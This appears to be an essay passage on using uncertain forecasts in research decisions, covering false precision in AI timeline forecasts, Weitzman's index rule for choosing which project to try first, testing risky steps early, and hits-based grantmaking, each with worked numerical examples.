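One objection to numerical forecasts is false precision. A median of "August 2027" implies knowledge to the month, and a reader may remember the date and forget the range. Forecasters can fix this by rounding and by showing the range first. A model with the wrong structure is harder to fix. Drawing thousands of values for each parameter shows how uncertain the result is if the equations are right, but no parameter values would turn a model of expert systems into a model of neural networks. Forecasters could also reserve some probability for the whole model being mistaken. Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low, though that figure was itself a guess.

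Free parameters are a problem mainly when there is too little data to determine them. Removing a parameter does not always remove the assumption behind it. For example, METR's original trend line has no parameter for accelerating growth, so it gives the same dates as a model that has one set to zero. Still, a simpler model lets people see which assumptions matter, and it gives forecasters fewer ways to adjust the answer without noticing.

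Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of general AI to construct scenarios, not to choose a single date to plan around. Military planners similarly prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues also point out that officials can learn little from a 20% forecast of an event about whether a particular policy would change that probability, and they suggest forecasting what would happen under different choices. A research funder would likewise estimate how much sooner a direction would pay off with her money than without it. That is usually harder than estimating the date, and the forecasting records described above do not test it.

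### Choosing what to try first

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman showed exactly which numbers someone needs when deciding which of several closed boxes to open. Each box costs something to open and contains an uncertain prize, and she will keep only the best prize she finds. Research often looks like this, for example when a company explores several methods for the same task and will use only one.

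Suppose a project costs *c* to try and has probability *p* of producing a prize *V*, and otherwise produces nothing. If she already holds a prize worth *z*, trying the project gains her *V* − *z* with probability *p*. It is worth the cost as long as *p* × (*V* − *z*) is more than *c*, that is, as long as *z* is below

index = *V* − *c*/*p*

Weitzman proved that a researcher should try the project with the highest index first and stop once she finds a payoff larger than the index of every untried project.

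A researcher might choose between a long shot with a 10% chance of a prize of 100 and a safer project with a 50% chance of a prize of 60. Each costs 5 to try. The long shot's index is 100 − 5/0.1 = 50, and the safer project's is 60 − 5/0.5 = 50, so it doesn't matter which she tries first. On its own, the safer project has an expected profit of 25 and the long shot only 5, but she can still try the safer project if the long shot fails.

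Suppose she is unsure about the 10%. If the true chance is 5%, the long shot's index falls to 0 and she should try it second. If it is 20%, the index rises to 75 and she should try it first. Few people could reliably tell these chances apart for a research idea, so the rule seems to require more precision than anyone has. The next table shows how much a mistake would cost by comparing her expected profit under three plans. In the first two, she follows Weitzman's rule for stopping, using the true chance.

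| True chance of the long shot | Its index | Long shot first | Safer project first | Safer project only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 23.75 | 25 | 25 |
| 10% | 50 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 25 |
| 20% | 75 | 35 | 34 | 25 |

Getting the order wrong costs her at most 5% of her expected profit in these cases, while refusing to consider the long shot costs her 29% when the true chance is 20%. A rough estimate is therefore enough here, as long as it doesn't lead her to rule out a project worth trying. She would need better numbers if each attempt used up much of her budget, because she might not be able to afford a second.

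Weitzman's rule assumes that a funder knows each project's odds of success and that the projects are unrelated. In research, one method's failure often changes the odds for others, because they may share an obstacle. The rule also doesn't apply to a funder who can use every success, such as one who supports both speech recognition and protein design, because success in one doesn't reduce the value of success in the other. Thompson sampling, which spreads grants according to each direction's chance of being the best, may suit her better if she can change her grants as results come in.

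### Steps that must all succeed

A single project often has several parts that all have to work. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Jacob Steinhardt, who sponsored the 2021 forecasting contest, advises researchers to start with the parts likely to reveal failure quickly, although many people prefer to begin with the easy ones.

Suppose a new training method needs both a mathematical trick and a large piece of software. The trick takes a month to test and has a 30% chance of working. The software takes six months to write and has a 90% chance of working. The project has a 27% chance of success in either order. If the researcher tests the trick first, she spends an average of 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8 months before finishing or giving up. If she writes the software first, she spends an average of 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 6.9 months.

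This choice hardly depends on the forecast. If the trick had a 60% chance of working, starting with it would still take only 4.6 months on average. Writing the software first would make sense only if that chance were above 98%. A researcher can usually tell whether a risky step is that likely to work, even if she can't tell whether its chance is closer to 30% or 60%.

### Grants that mostly fail

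*Hits-based Giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) argues that a foundation can do well even if most of its grants achieve little, as long as a few achieve a great deal. Karnofsky cites the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research that led to the Green Revolution as an example. He warns that a funder who demands strong evidence or wide expert agreement beforehand will reject many of the best opportunities. Like Weitzman's rule, his approach favours projects that are unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable if they did, but he relies more on knowledge of a field and judgement of people than on a formula.

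The approach needs some estimate of the odds, because otherwise any grant with a large enough imagined prize would qualify. Suppose each grant costs 5 and a success is worth 400. The average grant returns 8 at a 2% chance of success and 4 at a 1% chance, so the programme is worth running only at the higher rate. A funder would learn the true rate very slowly from experience. After 50 grants, she has a 36% chance of having seen no successes if the rate is 2%, and a 61% chance if it is 1%, so even 50 straight failures would barely help her tell the two apart.

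A researcher can learn faster from predictions about intermediate results, such as whether a method will work in a small model within a year. These resolve often enough for her to score a few dozen, although a method can work in a small model and still never prove useful.
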